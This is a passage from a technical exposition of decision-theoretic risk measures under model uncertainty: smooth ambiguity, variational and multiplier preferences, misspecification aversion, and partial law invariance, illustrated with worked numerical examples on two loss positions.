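| close to 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 4.86 |

The sum inside the logarithm is at least 0.25 × exp(5α), so the value of B is at least 5 − ln(4)/α. It never exceeds 5, so it converges to 5, the maxmin value, as α grows. A smaller positive weight on the 5% model would slow the convergence but not change the limit. Maxmin over the models with positive weight is therefore the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

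This formula is cash-invariant but not positively homogeneous. With α = 1, B has a value of 3.67, while a position twice its size has a value of 8.61, which is more than double. A tenth of B costs 0.216, or 2.16 per unit, and the cost per unit approaches 2 as the fraction shrinks. A bank with no other exposure would therefore insure a small enough part of B for any premium above 2 per unit. A maxmin bank would demand 5 per unit however small the part, and would pay at most 1 per unit for protection against the same event, so it would not trade at prices between 1 and 5.

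Economists call this behaviour a kink in preferences. In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) treats the smooth model's lack of kinks as a drawback, since kinks help to explain asset markets and experiments on portfolio choice. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that kinks are separate from ambiguity aversion. ES is evidence for their view, because it is law-invariant and has a kink of the same kind.

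### Betting on which model is right

Epstein objects mainly to the axiom about bets on which model is right. He describes an urn with three balls, one labelled r and the other two each labelled b or g in unknown proportion. The label drawn from this urn determines the contents of a second urn. If the label is r, the second urn holds one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the second urn holds one red and two blue balls, and if it is g, one red and two green.

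For bets on the second urn, Epstein expects the usual choices from Ellsberg's three-colour urn: red over blue, and "blue or green" over "red or green". He expects the same pattern for bets on the labels, where r has a known chance of 1/3. But if the contents of the second urn are the models, the axiom requires expected utility for bets on the labels, which excludes the pattern. He objects that these bets are the more ambiguous ones, because the description guarantees a chance of at least 1/9 for blue and for green but no minimum chance for b or g.

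He also changes the information about the first urn. It now has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and the person learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. A bet on blue should become more attractive. But b and g remain interchangeable, so μ still gives each label probability 1/3, and only a change in φ can explain the difference. If φ changes with the information, it is not a fixed trait of the person, and economists cannot use a φ measured in an urn experiment to explain asset prices.

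Klibanoff and colleagues reply that Epstein has chosen the wrong states. His states record only the colour from the second urn and leave no room for information about the first urn's contents. They use states that record both draws, and give the first urn six balls, two of them labelled r. The models are then the five possible divisions of the other four balls between b and g. With equal weights on these models, a linear u and φ(x) = √x, the sure amounts equivalent to bets of $100 are:

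| Bet wins on | Before any news | After news that b and g each appear at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Blue | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| Label b | 25.2 | 31.8 |

The bet on label b is worth less than the bet on blue, as Epstein thought it should be. The news makes both more attractive without any change in φ, because it rules out the two most extreme models.

This answers the urn example, but the value of a position now depends on how the analyst divides the uncertainty. Suppose that B's event has a probability of 5% if a new law passes and 1% otherwise, and that the chance of the law passing is either 0 or 1/2, with equal weights, so the overall weight of 5% is again 1/4. If the models are the two probabilities, 1% and 5%, the value with φ(x) = x² is 2.65. If the models are the two possible chances of the law passing, as in the reply, the probability of B's event is 1% under one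 and 3% under the other, and the value is √5, or about 2.24. Epstein objects that enlarging the states in this way makes the axiom untestable when the first urn exists only in the person's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that analysts can test it whenever the urn is real, and that the states should cover all the information the person has.

The two sides also disagree about known odds. Suppose the person is told that the first urn's composition matches her weights μ exactly. Epstein argues that her preferences should not change. She would then still avoid blue even though she knows every probability, and ambiguity aversion would amount to a mistake in combining probabilities. Laboratory experiments do find a connection between ambiguity aversion and this mistake. With the larger state space, however, the news leaves only one model, so she treats blue and red alike.

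A position that is half B and half a second position of the same kind, whose right model is independent of B's, has an expected loss of 1, 3 or 5, with weights 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16. With φ(x) = x², diversifying lowers the value from about 2.65 for B alone to √5.5, or about 2.35. The worst-case expected loss is 5 in both cases. Epstein finds it natural that an ambiguity-averse person sees no benefit in such a mixture. Klibanoff and colleagues think that she should see one, and cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which ambiguity-averse subjects tended to prefer the mixture. For a bank with many poorly understood risks, the view of Klibanoff and colleagues is more sensible, provided that the models really are independent.

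### Can choices reveal the weights?

Separating beliefs from attitudes is useful only if an observer can recover μ and φ, and choices between ordinary positions may not be enough to do so. With a linear φ, an observer can recover only the average ν from these choices. Even with φ(x) = x², the value of a position that depends on B's event alone is determined by the mean of the models' probabilities and the mean of their squares. A person who gives weight 1/2 each to probabilities of about 0.27% and 3.73% therefore values all of these positions exactly as the bank does with 1% and 5%.

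Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, solve this problem for models that a person believes she could identify from observations. For example, someone may check an urn's contents later, or an event's long-run frequency may reveal its probability. Denti and Pomatto require the state to determine which model is right, so bets on the model become ordinary acts.

Their central axiom uses the events for which the person obeys the sure-thing principle, both on the event and on its complement. If she likes f at least as much as g given each of these events, then she must also like a mixture of f with any third act at least as much as the same mixture of g with that act. Her preferences satisfy this axiom, along with ordering, monotonicity, continuity and two of Savage's axioms restricted to these events, exactly when they are smooth ambiguity preferences with identifiable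 models. Unless φ is linear, her choices then determine μ uniquely, and φ up to a change of scale and level.

The events that satisfy the sure-thing principle are those that carry information about which model is right. Denti and Pomatto therefore also describe her as having a single prediction ν that she does not fully trust, and treat these events as the information she lacks. For B, she predicts 2%, but with that information she would predict 1% or 5%. An observer can identify these events from her choices, so the theorem doesn't need Epstein's disputed axiom. It requires μ to be spread over a continuum of models, so it doesn't cover a case with only two. The observer also still needs to see choices that depend on which model is right. Epstein had pointed out that such choices are hard to observe outside the laboratory.

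In *Second-Order Representations*, Evren (2024) uses reactions to news instead. If the bank learns that the probability of B's event is above 3%, its value for B rises to 5, while the value for the person with 0.27% and 3.73% rises only to 3.73. Evren also shows how to find the weights by comparing acts with two-stage lotteries. Suppose the bank is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives, with probability γ, a 5% risk of losing 100 and otherwise a 1% risk. Then γ is its weight on the 5% model. This works only if the bank treats its doubts about B like a lottery with known odds, which is the assumption Epstein criticises. Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025), in *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, give conditions under which an investor's demand for consumption and assets is enough for identification.

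### When a worst case reduces to one model

The worst case over many models sometimes equals the figure under a single model, which can be a Bayesian average. Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, prove results of this kind for one family of risk measures. They start from one rule ρ for all positions. Under a model P, the figure for X is the lowest that ρ gives to any position that equals X with P-probability 1. Losses on events that have probability zero under P therefore do not count, and P affects the figure only through which events these are. Adding to these events never raises the figure.

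Take a collection of models that contains every average of its members, including averages of infinite sequences. Suppose that P gives an event probability zero exactly when every model in the collection does. Then the highest figure over the collection equals the figure under P. It is no higher because every model in the collection gives probability zero to every event that P does, and no lower because some average in the collection gives probability zero to exactly the same events as P.

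The collection must include the averages. Suppose there are three equally likely states under the reference model, and the rule is ES over the worst two thirds of cases, so no model in its prior set gives any state a probability above 1/2. A position loses 100 in the second and third states. A model that rules out the second state gives a figure of 50, because the first and third states must then each have probability 1/2. Ruling out the third state instead also gives 50. Under any average of the two models, all three states are possible and the figure is 100.

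The weights in this average do not matter as long as they are positive. When the models form a continuum, Cuchiero and colleagues also assume that a small change in the model's parameter changes the probabilities of all events only slightly. The average then works after one drops some models with a total weight of zero. The condition fails for stock prices with unknown volatility, since each level of volatility leads to price paths that the other levels rule out.

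Ordinary VaR and ES, recalculated under each model, do not belong to this family because they depend on how likely events are, not only on whether they are possible. For B, the higher ES under the two models is 100, while the ES under the average of the two models is 80.

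## Penalising departures from a reference model: variational preferences and robust control

Maxmin requires a set of candidate models, and the smooth ambiguity rule also requires weights on them. A bank may have only a single model P, which it built with care but does not fully trust, and no particular alternatives in mind. It can then consider every other probability model, but take each one less seriously the further it lies from P.

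### A cost for every model

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave this idea its general form. A person with variational preferences ranks acts by

min over all Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) }

The minimum runs over every probability measure Q, and c(Q) is the cost of using it. The cost is never negative, it is zero for at least one model, and it is a convex function of Q. The higher the cost of a model, the worse the act must do under that model before it affects the person's choice. For losses and linear utility, the formula becomes

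ρ(X) = max over all Q of { E_Q[X] − c(Q) }

Maxmin is the special case in which the cost is zero for the models in the prior set and infinite for all others. If the prior set contains only one model, the person maximises expected utility.

The axioms are those of maxmin, except that weak certainty independence replaces certainty independence. Suppose a person likes an equal mixture of f and a sure outcome at least as much as an equal mixture of g and the same sure outcome. Weak certainty independence requires her to keep this preference when a different sure outcome replaces the first one in both mixtures. Unlike certainty independence, it allows her preference to change when the proportions do. For risk measures, the axiom gives cash invariance without positive homogeneity.

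### Relative entropy as the cost

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had proposed the best-known cost in 2001, before the general theory existed. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe their approach as bringing robust control theory into decision theory. Engineers use robust control to design controllers that still work when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. The cost in Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion is a multiple λ of the relative entropy,

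R(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln(dQ/dP) ]

This is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each state's probability under Q to its probability under P. It is zero only if Q equals P, and infinite if some event has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P. A high λ means the bank trusts P.

The maximum has a closed form. Let G be the model whose density against P is exp(X/λ) / E[exp(X/λ)], so that G makes states with large losses more likely. The logarithm of dQ/dP is the logarithm of dQ/dG plus that of dG/dP, so for any Q

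R(Q‖P) = R(Q‖G) + E_Q[X]/λ − ln E[exp(X/λ)]

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[X] − λR(Q‖P) = λ ln E[exp(X/λ)] − λR(Q‖G)

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is smallest when Q = G. The maximum is therefore

ρ(X) = λ ln E[exp(X/λ)]

which is the entropic risk measure. The exponential formula in the last section had the same shape, but there the exponential applied to the expected loss under each model, and here it applies to the loss in each state.

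Take λ = 50, so that the formula multiplies each loss by 0.02. For position A,

ρ(A) = 50 × ln(0.98 + 0.02 × e²) ≈ 6.01

The table shows how the maximum comes about:

| Probability that Q gives A's event | Expected loss | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the model P) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.81 | 4.19 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 4.22 | 5.78 |
| 13.1% (the model G) | 13.10 | 7.09 | 6.01 |
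| 20% | 20.00 | 14.91 | 5.09 |

The same numbers illustrate weak certainty independence. The bank is indifferent between A and a sure loss of 6.01. But half of A has a value of 1.69, which is less than half of 6.01, so the bank prefers half of A to a sure loss of 3.01. Adding a sure loss of 5 to both options raises both values by 5, so the preference stays the same.

B has the same law as A, so its value is also 6.01. The bank has allowed for every possible error in P, yet its capital is the same with 10,000 records as with 100, because relative entropy penalises a rise in the probability of A's event from 2% to 13.1% exactly as much as the same rise for B's event.

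### Why every divergence has this property

The usual alternatives to relative entropy, the φ-divergences, would not help. They have the form E[φ(dQ/dP)] for some convex function φ, so they depend only on the law of the density under P. For example, if the penalty is λ/2 times the average squared deviation of the density from 1, the value is the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2λ, as long as the worst-case density stays non-negative. With λ = 50, the value is 2 + 196/100 = 3.96 for both A and B.

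*Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (Lacker, 2015) proves the general result. A convex risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition is law-invariant exactly when it has a penalty function that never rises under any relabelling of the states that preserves all of P's probabilities, such as exchanging A's event with B's. A model that makes A's event more likely then has a counterpart that does the same for B's event with no greater penalty.

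Lacker calls a cost a divergence if, among other properties, it never increases when one merges states or blurs them with random noise. Merge all states in which X loses the same amount. What remains is P's law for X and Q's law for X, and the cost of moving from one to the other is no more than the original cost. The maximum therefore becomes

ρ(X) = max over laws ν of { mean of ν − cost of ν relative to the law of X }

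and nothing about X except its law enters. Lacker also shows that the correspondence runs both ways. Every law-invariant convex risk measure is a worst case with some divergence as its penalty. For ES at 97.5%, the cost is zero for densities up to 40 and infinite beyond. So a supervisor who learns that a bank "guards against model error" by a divergence has learnt only that its measure is convex and law-invariant.

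As noted for maxmin, A and B usually also have the same worst-case value over a ball, the set of all models within a given distance of P. With a limit of 0.142 on relative entropy, that value is 13.1. *What's in a ball?* (2015) points out that the choice of divergence determines which alternative models are considered, so the analysis is only as convincing as that choice.

Many optimisation problems start from the law of the position and do not specify states, so the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) does not tie its risk measures to any particular probability space. One then takes the worst case over a ball around the position's own law. With a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.1, the loss of 100 in A can grow to 105, which raises the ES from 80 to 84, and the same happens to B. If one knows only the mean and the variance, the worst-case ES at 97.5% for either position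 is the mean plus √39 standard deviations, or 2 + 6.245 × 14 = 89.4. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) gives formulas of this kind for all law-invariant coherent risk measures. Positions with the same law have the same ball as long as the radius is the same for all positions.

The Wasserstein distance is an exception. It measures how far probability has to move between states to turn one model into another, so it requires a distance between states. If calm states lie close to B's event and far from A's, a small shift can make B's event much more likely but not A's, and the values of A and B differ. This difference comes from the distances between states, so it reflects the quality of the evidence only if those distances were chosen to reflect it.

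### Fear of a wrong model, or dislike of risk?

The entropic value also represents the preferences of a person who trusts P completely and whose disutility from a loss of x is exp(x/50). This person ranks positions by E[exp(X/50)], which gives the same ranking as a person with linear utility who doubts P and has λ = 50. Strzalecki (2007), in a draft of *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, concluded that no observer can separate risk aversion from concern about the model using choices among such positions. The equivalence also explains why A and B are treated equally, since every expected utility maximiser is indifferent between positions with the same law.

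The two people differ once they can also choose lotteries with known odds. Offered a loss of 100 with a known chance of 2%, the person who doubts P values it at 2, because nothing about it depends on P. The person who trusts P values it at 6.01, like A. Strzalecki (2011), in the published *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, uses Ellsberg's urns to measure λ in this way. With linear utility and λ = 50, a $100 bet on the known urn is worth $50 and the same bet on the unknown urn only

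−50 × ln(0.5 + 0.5 × e⁻²) ≈ $28.3

Someone who values the unknown urn at $45 has a λ of about 250.

Strzalecki also identified the axiom that singles out the multiplier criterion. Maccheroni and his coauthors had doubted that there was one, since relative entropy looked to them like a convenient functional form. The axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, imposed on acts that pay lotteries. Together with the variational axioms and a continuity condition, it characterises multiplier preferences, provided that there are at least three disjoint events which the person does not treat as impossible. The argument has three steps:

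1. The sure-thing principle and the other axioms imply that she ranks acts by E[φ(u(f))] for some increasing function φ and some probability measure.
2. By weak certainty independence, adding the same amount of utility to two acts in every state never changes their ranking. So φ(x + k) must equal a multiple of φ(x) plus a constant, for every k.
3. The only increasing functions with this property are linear or exponential, and uncertainty aversion requires the concave kind.

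Relative entropy appears nowhere in the axioms, and it enters only through the closed form.

In a second version of the theory, Strzalecki replaces lotteries with given odds by two sources of uncertainty. Each source is a family of events that come from one mechanism, and the person doubts her probabilities for only one of the sources. If A's event belongs to the trusted source and B's to the other, A has a value of 2 and B a value of 6.01. She treats equal laws alike within each source but not between them. Requiring equal treatment throughout is much stronger, and Strzalecki proves in his other 2011 paper that, under a mild condition, it reduces variational preferences to expected utility. The axioms take the division into sources as given, so the bank itself must decide how long a record has to be before it trusts an event's probability.

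### Several models, all of them approximations

Banks and policymakers often have several serious models, and believe none of them exactly. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call these the structured models, and give a set of climate models as an example. All other probability measures are unstructured. They have no scientific motivation and serve only to test what happens if every structured model is wrong. With losses, the criterion is

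ρ(X) = max over all Q of { E_Q[X] − min over structured models q of c(Q, q) }

The cost of a model is its distance from the nearest structured model. If the distance is λ times relative entropy, one can exchange the order of the two steps and obtain

ρ(X) = max over structured models q of λ ln E_q[exp(X/λ)]

so the bank computes the entropic value under each structured model and takes the highest.

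Suppose that the structured models all give A's event a probability of 2% and B's event anything from 1% to 5%. With λ = 50, the worst structured model for B is the one with 5%:

ρ(B) = 50 × ln(0.95 + 0.05 × e²) ≈ 13.86

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst expected loss over the structured models | 2 | 5 |
| Entropic value under P alone | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| Entropic value under the worst structured model | 6.01 | 13.86 |

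The unstructured model that determines the value of B gives B's event a probability of 28%. The opposite positions A′ and B′ have values of 99.13 and 99.57, so the bank's choices again follow Ellsberg's pattern.

The unequal treatment comes entirely from the set of structured models. Two positions that have the same law under every structured model still get the same value if the cost is a φ-divergence. The increase from 2 to 6.01 for A comes from the fear that all the models are wrong, and it doesn't shrink however long A's record is. It would be the same for any other event that has probability 2% under every structured model.

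#### The axioms

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the decision maker two preferences. Her mental preference ranks one act above another only if the case is clear, and may leave many pairs unranked. Her behavioural preference is complete, because in the end she has to choose. Take the choice between B and a sure loss of 10. The entropic value of B is 3.10 under the model with 1% and 13.86 under the model with 5%. The first model favours B and the second favours the sure loss, so her mental preference doesn't rank them. Two axioms connect the preferences:

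- Consistency: if she mentally prefers f to g, she chooses f over g.
- Caution: unless she mentally prefers an uncertain act to a sure outcome, she chooses the sure outcome.

By caution, she takes the sure loss of 10. She would choose A over it, since A's value is 6.01 under every structured model.

Other axioms connect her preferences to the structured models. She is indifferent between two acts that agree with probability 1 under all of these models. A second coherence axiom identifies which models she takes seriously. Stated for losses, it requires that the value of every position is at least its expected loss under Q if and only if Q is a structured model, a mixture of structured models or a limit of such mixtures. ES under P violates this axiom if P is the only structured model, because it is also at least the expected loss under every other model whose density with respect to P is at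 most 40.

The remaining axioms relate preferences given different sets of structured models. If f is mentally better than g given a set of models, it remains so when further information shrinks the set. If f is mentally better than g given each model alone, it is also mentally better given the whole set. Together with a continuity condition, the axioms are equivalent to the criterion above, with the same cost function for every set.

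Weak certainty independence matters here too. If the mental preference satisfied full certainty independence, doubling a position would double its value, and the cost of a model could only be zero or infinite. Only structured models and their mixtures may have zero cost, so all others would have infinite cost, and the criterion would reduce to maxmin over the structured models. The decision maker might know that all her models are wrong, but this would not affect her choices. Fear of misspecification, as modelled here, therefore has to grow more than in proportion to the size of the position. With λ = 50, A is worth 6.01 and twice A is worth 36.4. This lack of proportionality is the main practical drawback of the approach, since regulators who want capital to be proportional to position size cannot accept it.

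### Two parameters for two kinds of doubt

Caution is a strong axiom. Without it, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues obtain a larger family in which the decision maker computes a robust value under each structured model and then combines them by some increasing rule. One rule is the smooth ambiguity formula, with weights μ on the models:

ρ(X) = ξ ln( Σ μ(q) × exp(v_q(X)/ξ) ), where v_q(X) = λ ln E_q[exp(X/λ)]

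The parameter λ measures trust in each model, and ξ measures trust in the weights. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret a model's weight as the probability that the model is the best approximation, rather than that it is right, because every model is wrong.

With weights of 3/4 on the 1% model and 1/4 on the 5% model, and λ = 50, the value of A is 6.01 for every ξ, because both models agree about it. The value of B depends on ξ:

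| ξ | Value of B |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 13.86 |
| 5 | 8.42 |
| 10 | 7.04 |
| 50 | 6.01 |
| very large | 5.79 |

When ξ equals λ, B has the same value as A. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves that the two penalties then merge into a single penalty on the Bayesian average of the models, which here gives B's event a probability of 2%, and that this happens only if the parameters are equal. A bank that sets both parameters to the same number for convenience, as economists often do, is therefore back to a law-invariant measure, even though it has several models and two kinds of doubt. If ξ is larger than λ, the bank charges less for B than for A, because disagreement between models then worries it less than ordinary risk within a model.

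For small positions, Hashidate shows that the decision maker behaves as if she had one parameter, a blend of λ and ξ. The weight on ξ is the share of the position's variance that comes from disagreement among the models. The total variance of B is 196, and the difference between the models' expected losses, 1 and 5, contributes only 3 of that, or 1.5%. If B is split into 100 contracts of one hundredth the size, with events that are independent under each model but all have probability 1% under one model and 5% under the other, the variance within the models falls from 193 to 1.93. The disagreement still contributes 3, so its share rises to 61%. Ambiguity therefore matters most in large, apparently diversified portfolios that depend on the same doubtful model, as the mortgage pools of 2007 did. Because this share varies across positions, an observer can also recover λ and ξ separately from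 choices.

*Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) gives axioms for the separation. For example, an investor who assumes that stock returns are normally distributed might want to hedge against fatter tails even after learning which normal distribution fits best, which would reveal her fear of misspecification. Of two people, the one who penalises departures from the model less is more averse to misspecification, whatever their attitudes to ambiguity. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) also splits uncertainty aversion into aversion to ambiguity and aversion to misspecification.

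Maselli also gives an example where the distinction changes the result. A monopolist sets a price to maximise her worst-case profit over a set of distributions of buyers' valuations. Ball and Kattwinkel had found that her guaranteed profit can collapse to zero if the true distribution lies outside the set by an arbitrarily small amount. With any finite penalty on distributions outside the set, the guarantee no longer collapses.

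### Choosing the penalty

A bank that adopts one of these criteria must choose the form and size of the penalty. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) treats different penalty functions as different attitudes to misspecification, and uses additional axioms to narrow the choice. The form can matter a good deal, as the figures of 6.01 and 3.96 for A show, but the size matters more. With relative entropy, the value of A is 3.38 for λ = 100, 27.5 for λ = 20 and 60.9 for λ = 10.

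Ellsberg bets can reveal a person's λ, but a bank wants a value that it can justify from data. Strzalecki mentions detection error probabilities, a heuristic by Anderson, Hansen and Sargent. The bank computes the worst-case model for a given λ and calculates how often a likelihood-ratio test on the available data would confuse that model with P. If the test would hardly ever do so, the bank is guarding against a model that the data would already have ruled out.

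With λ = 50, the event has probability 13.1% under the worst-case model. With 100 periods of data, the test chooses P over the worst-case model if the event happens at most six times. It is wrong with probability 0.4% if P is right and 1.8% if the worst-case model is right, about 1% on average. So λ = 50 is too cautious even for B's short record. With λ = 80, the worst-case probability is 6.6%, the average error is 12%, and the value of B is 3.9. For A's record of 10,000 periods, an average error of 12% corresponds to a λ of about 600, and the value of A is 2.2.

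The calculation distinguishes A from B only because it uses a different λ for each. With a single λ for the whole of P, it treats them equally. Hansen and Sargent's macroeconomic applications usually have one model of the whole economy and one λ, so this issue doesn't arise. A bank with thousands of positions would need many parameters and a rule for combining them.

If all the models are wrong, more data do not remove the problem, because Bayesian weights settle on the models closest to the truth. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) therefore adds a fixed margin ε, separate from the attitude to ambiguity, so that even in the long run the decision maker doesn't understate the quantity of interest.

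Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the penalty depend on how well the models have fitted so far. His decision maker averages the robust values over the structured models, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and after t periods sets

λ = c × t / LLR

Here c is a positive constant, and LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the best unstructured model fits the data than the best structured one. If the structured models fit badly, LLR grows in proportion to t and λ stays low.

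In one of Lanzani's examples, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the decision maker considers only two models, in which the probability of heads is 90% or 40%. She can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out. The 40% model fits better, so a Bayesian comes to believe it, bets on tails, and loses 0.2 per round on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the average log-likelihood ratio per round approaches 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081, and if c is below 0.2 she eventually stays out.

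Lanzani proves that, for suitable c and under some conditions on the models, the rule guarantees nearly the payoff of the safest action even if the models are wrong, and nearly the best possible payoff if one of them is right. No rule that is always much stricter or always much more lenient achieves both in every problem. He also shows which decision criteria misspecified learners end up using if their behaviour settles down. Those who forgive bad fit too easily maximise expected utility under the best-fitting models. Those who react too strongly become maxmin decision makers over a very large set. Those who follow his rule use the multiplier criterion with the best-fitting models as reference.

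However, the rule lowers λ when P fits the data badly, not when data are scarce. P fits the records of both A and B perfectly, so for both of them LLR is zero, λ is infinite, and the value is 2.

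## Equal treatment only where the model is trusted: partial and scenario-based law invariance

A bank with short records can list the events whose probabilities it trusts and require equal treatment only for positions that depend on those events, instead of adjusting a penalty.

### A trusted source

Shen and colleagues call this requirement partial law invariance. The bank starts with a model P for all events and then picks a source G, the family of events about which it has no doubts. If an event is in G, so is its complement, and G also contains the union of any sequence of its events. A position depends on G if, for every amount x, the event that the loss exceeds x is in G. A risk measure ρ is G-law-invariant if

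X and Y depend on G and have the same law under P ⟹ ρ(X) = ρ(Y)

If G contains every event, this is ordinary law invariance. If G contains A's event but not B's, the bank may charge different amounts for A and B. It must still charge A the same as any other loss of 100 on a trusted event with probability 2%.

Like ordinary law invariance, partial law invariance restricts little unless G contains enough events, so Shen and colleagues assume that P is atomless on G. An insurance portfolio with a long record and a continuous loss distribution would generate such a G, as would a random number generator.

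Many theories of ambiguity already have this property. In maxmin, smooth ambiguity and variational preferences, when all of a decision maker's models agree on a lottery's odds, its value to her depends only on its distribution. Experimenters also rely on the property when they ask which known chance of winning $1 a person finds as good as winning $1 if some uncertain event occurs. The answer is meaningful only if the person treats all events with the same known chance alike.

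### The representation theorem

Shen and colleagues prove that a coherent measure with the necessary continuity is G-law-invariant exactly when

ρ(X) = sup over Q in S of E_Q[X]

for some convex set S whose restriction to G is law-invariant once one adds its limits. To restrict a model to G, one keeps only the probabilities that it gives to events in G.

The set of candidate models for A and B fails the test for full law invariance but can pass this one. Suppose every candidate agrees with P on all events in G. Then the candidates all equal P when restricted to G, and a set that contains only P is law-invariant.

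The theorem also gives a recipe for new measures:

1. Choose a law-invariant coherent measure for the trusted positions, such as ES.
2. Write it as a worst case over models that are defined only on G.
3. Extend each of these models to all events, in one way or in several.
4. Take the worst case over all the extensions.

Trusted positions keep their ES whichever extensions the bank chooses. Because the bank has this choice, partial law invariance does not by itself make it more careful about B. An example is the entropic value with λ = 50 when B's event is independent of G. Shen and colleagues describe two G-law-invariant versions of this measure. One calculates the entropic value in each state of the source and then averages the results. The other averages the losses within each state and then calculates the entropic value of those averages.

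| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the entropic values | 2 | 6.01 |
| Entropic value of the averages | 6.01 | 2 |

With the second version, the bank would hold less capital for the poorly understood position. Shen and colleagues stress that both calculations use only P, so the difference between A and B has nothing to do with ambiguity. A bank that wants to be cautious about B has to choose extensions that reflect that caution.

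They also study a stronger property, strong partial law invariance, which allows a representation like Kusuoka's. Under this property, X + Z and Y + Z need the same capital whenever X and Y are trusted positions with the same law and Z is a doubtful position whose average loss is zero in every state of the source. The measure is then a supremum of mixtures of ES, applied to the part of the position that the source predicts, plus an adjustment for the rest.

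The stronger property is so demanding that even ordinary ES violates it, because ES depends on whether the doubtful losses fall in the same states as the trusted ones. Let Z be an even chance of losing or gaining 100 if A's event happens, and zero otherwise. Let Y lose 100 on a trusted event of probability 2% that never coincides with A's. Then A + Z loses 200 with probability 1%, and its ES under P is 80, while Y + Z loses 100 with probability 3%, and its ES is 100.

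### Expected Shortfall with a trusted source

The version of ES that Shen and colleagues recommend is the worst case over models that agree with P on G. For calculations they use all such models whose density against P is at most 1/(1 − β). The number β, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures the bank's doubts about P outside the source. With β = 0 the set contains only P. They show that

ρ(X) = min over x of { x + E[ ES_β((X − x)⁺ | G) ] / 0.025 }

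where ES_β( · | G) is the ES at level β, calculated separately for each state of the source. For A + B with β = 0.6 and B's event independent of G, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The density can be at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The models can therefore raise the probability of B's event from 2% to 5%, whether or not A's event happens.
2. Take x = 100. If A's event happens, the loss exceeds 100 only if B's event happens too, so the worst expected excess is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If A's event does not happen, the loss never exceeds 100.
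3. All the models agree that A's event has probability 2%, so the average excess is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.
4. The value is 100 + 0.1/0.025 = 104, and no other x gives a lower one.

| β | Largest density | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 101.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 80 | 88.9 | 101.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 80 | 100 | 102 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 80 | 100 | 104 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 180 |

The capital for A stays at 80 however much the bank doubts the rest of the model. The last column shows a weakness of using a single β to limit both the error in B's probability and the error in the dependence between A and B. To cover the range up to 5%, the bank needs β = 0.6. To cover the possibility that B's event always accompanies A's, it needs models that raise the probability of both events together from 0.04% to 2%, a factor of 50. A set wide enough to include those models also contains one in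 which B's event is certain.

A single β also doesn't distinguish between degrees of doubt. For a position that is independent of the source, the formula gives ordinary ES at the stricter level 1 − 0.025 × (1 − β), which is 98% for β = 0.2. Two such positions in the doubtful group therefore get the same capital if they have the same law under P, even if the records for one are much better than for the other.

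#### A portfolio of two assets

Shen and colleagues use this measure to divide an investment between two assets. Under P, the percentage losses of the assets are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and each has a standard deviation of 10%. The investor trusts the distribution of the first asset's loss, so G consists of the events that depend only on that loss. She picks the mix with the lowest worst-case ES at the 95% level.

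If both assets have an average loss of zero and β = 0, she splits her money equally. The ES of this mix is about 17.9% of the investment, compared with 20.6% for either asset alone. As β rises, the best mix shifts steadily towards the first asset, until she puts everything into it. The same shift occurs, but is weaker, if the second asset has an expected gain of 5% or 10%.

They also fix β at 0.95 and vary the standard deviation of the second asset. When the standard deviation is very small, the investor puts everything into the second asset despite her doubts, because even under its worst models it looks better than the well-understood first asset. When the standard deviation is large, she moves towards the first.

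This behaviour is sensible if her trust is justified. She gives up diversification that would lower ES under P by about 2.7 percentage points, to avoid an asset she doesn't understand. But if the standard deviation of the first asset is really 15%, a portfolio with everything in that asset has an ES of 30.9%, compared with 22.5% for the equal split. An investor puts more money in a source she trusts, so a mistake about that source raises her risk more than it would under a measure that treats both assets alike.

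### Several sources, each with its own attitude

A bank often trusts its model of each loss's distribution but not its model of how the losses depend on each other. Shen and colleagues therefore extend the definition to several sources. A measure can be law-invariant on the source of loss X and on the source of loss Y, but not on the source they generate together, which includes events such as "X + Y exceeds 100".

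For example, let X and Y be normal with mean zero and standard deviation 10, and suppose their correlation could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The worst-case ES at 97.5% is 23.4 for each loss alone and 40.5 for their sum. A third, well-understood loss with the same law as the sum under the model with zero correlation would have a worst-case ES of only 33.1.

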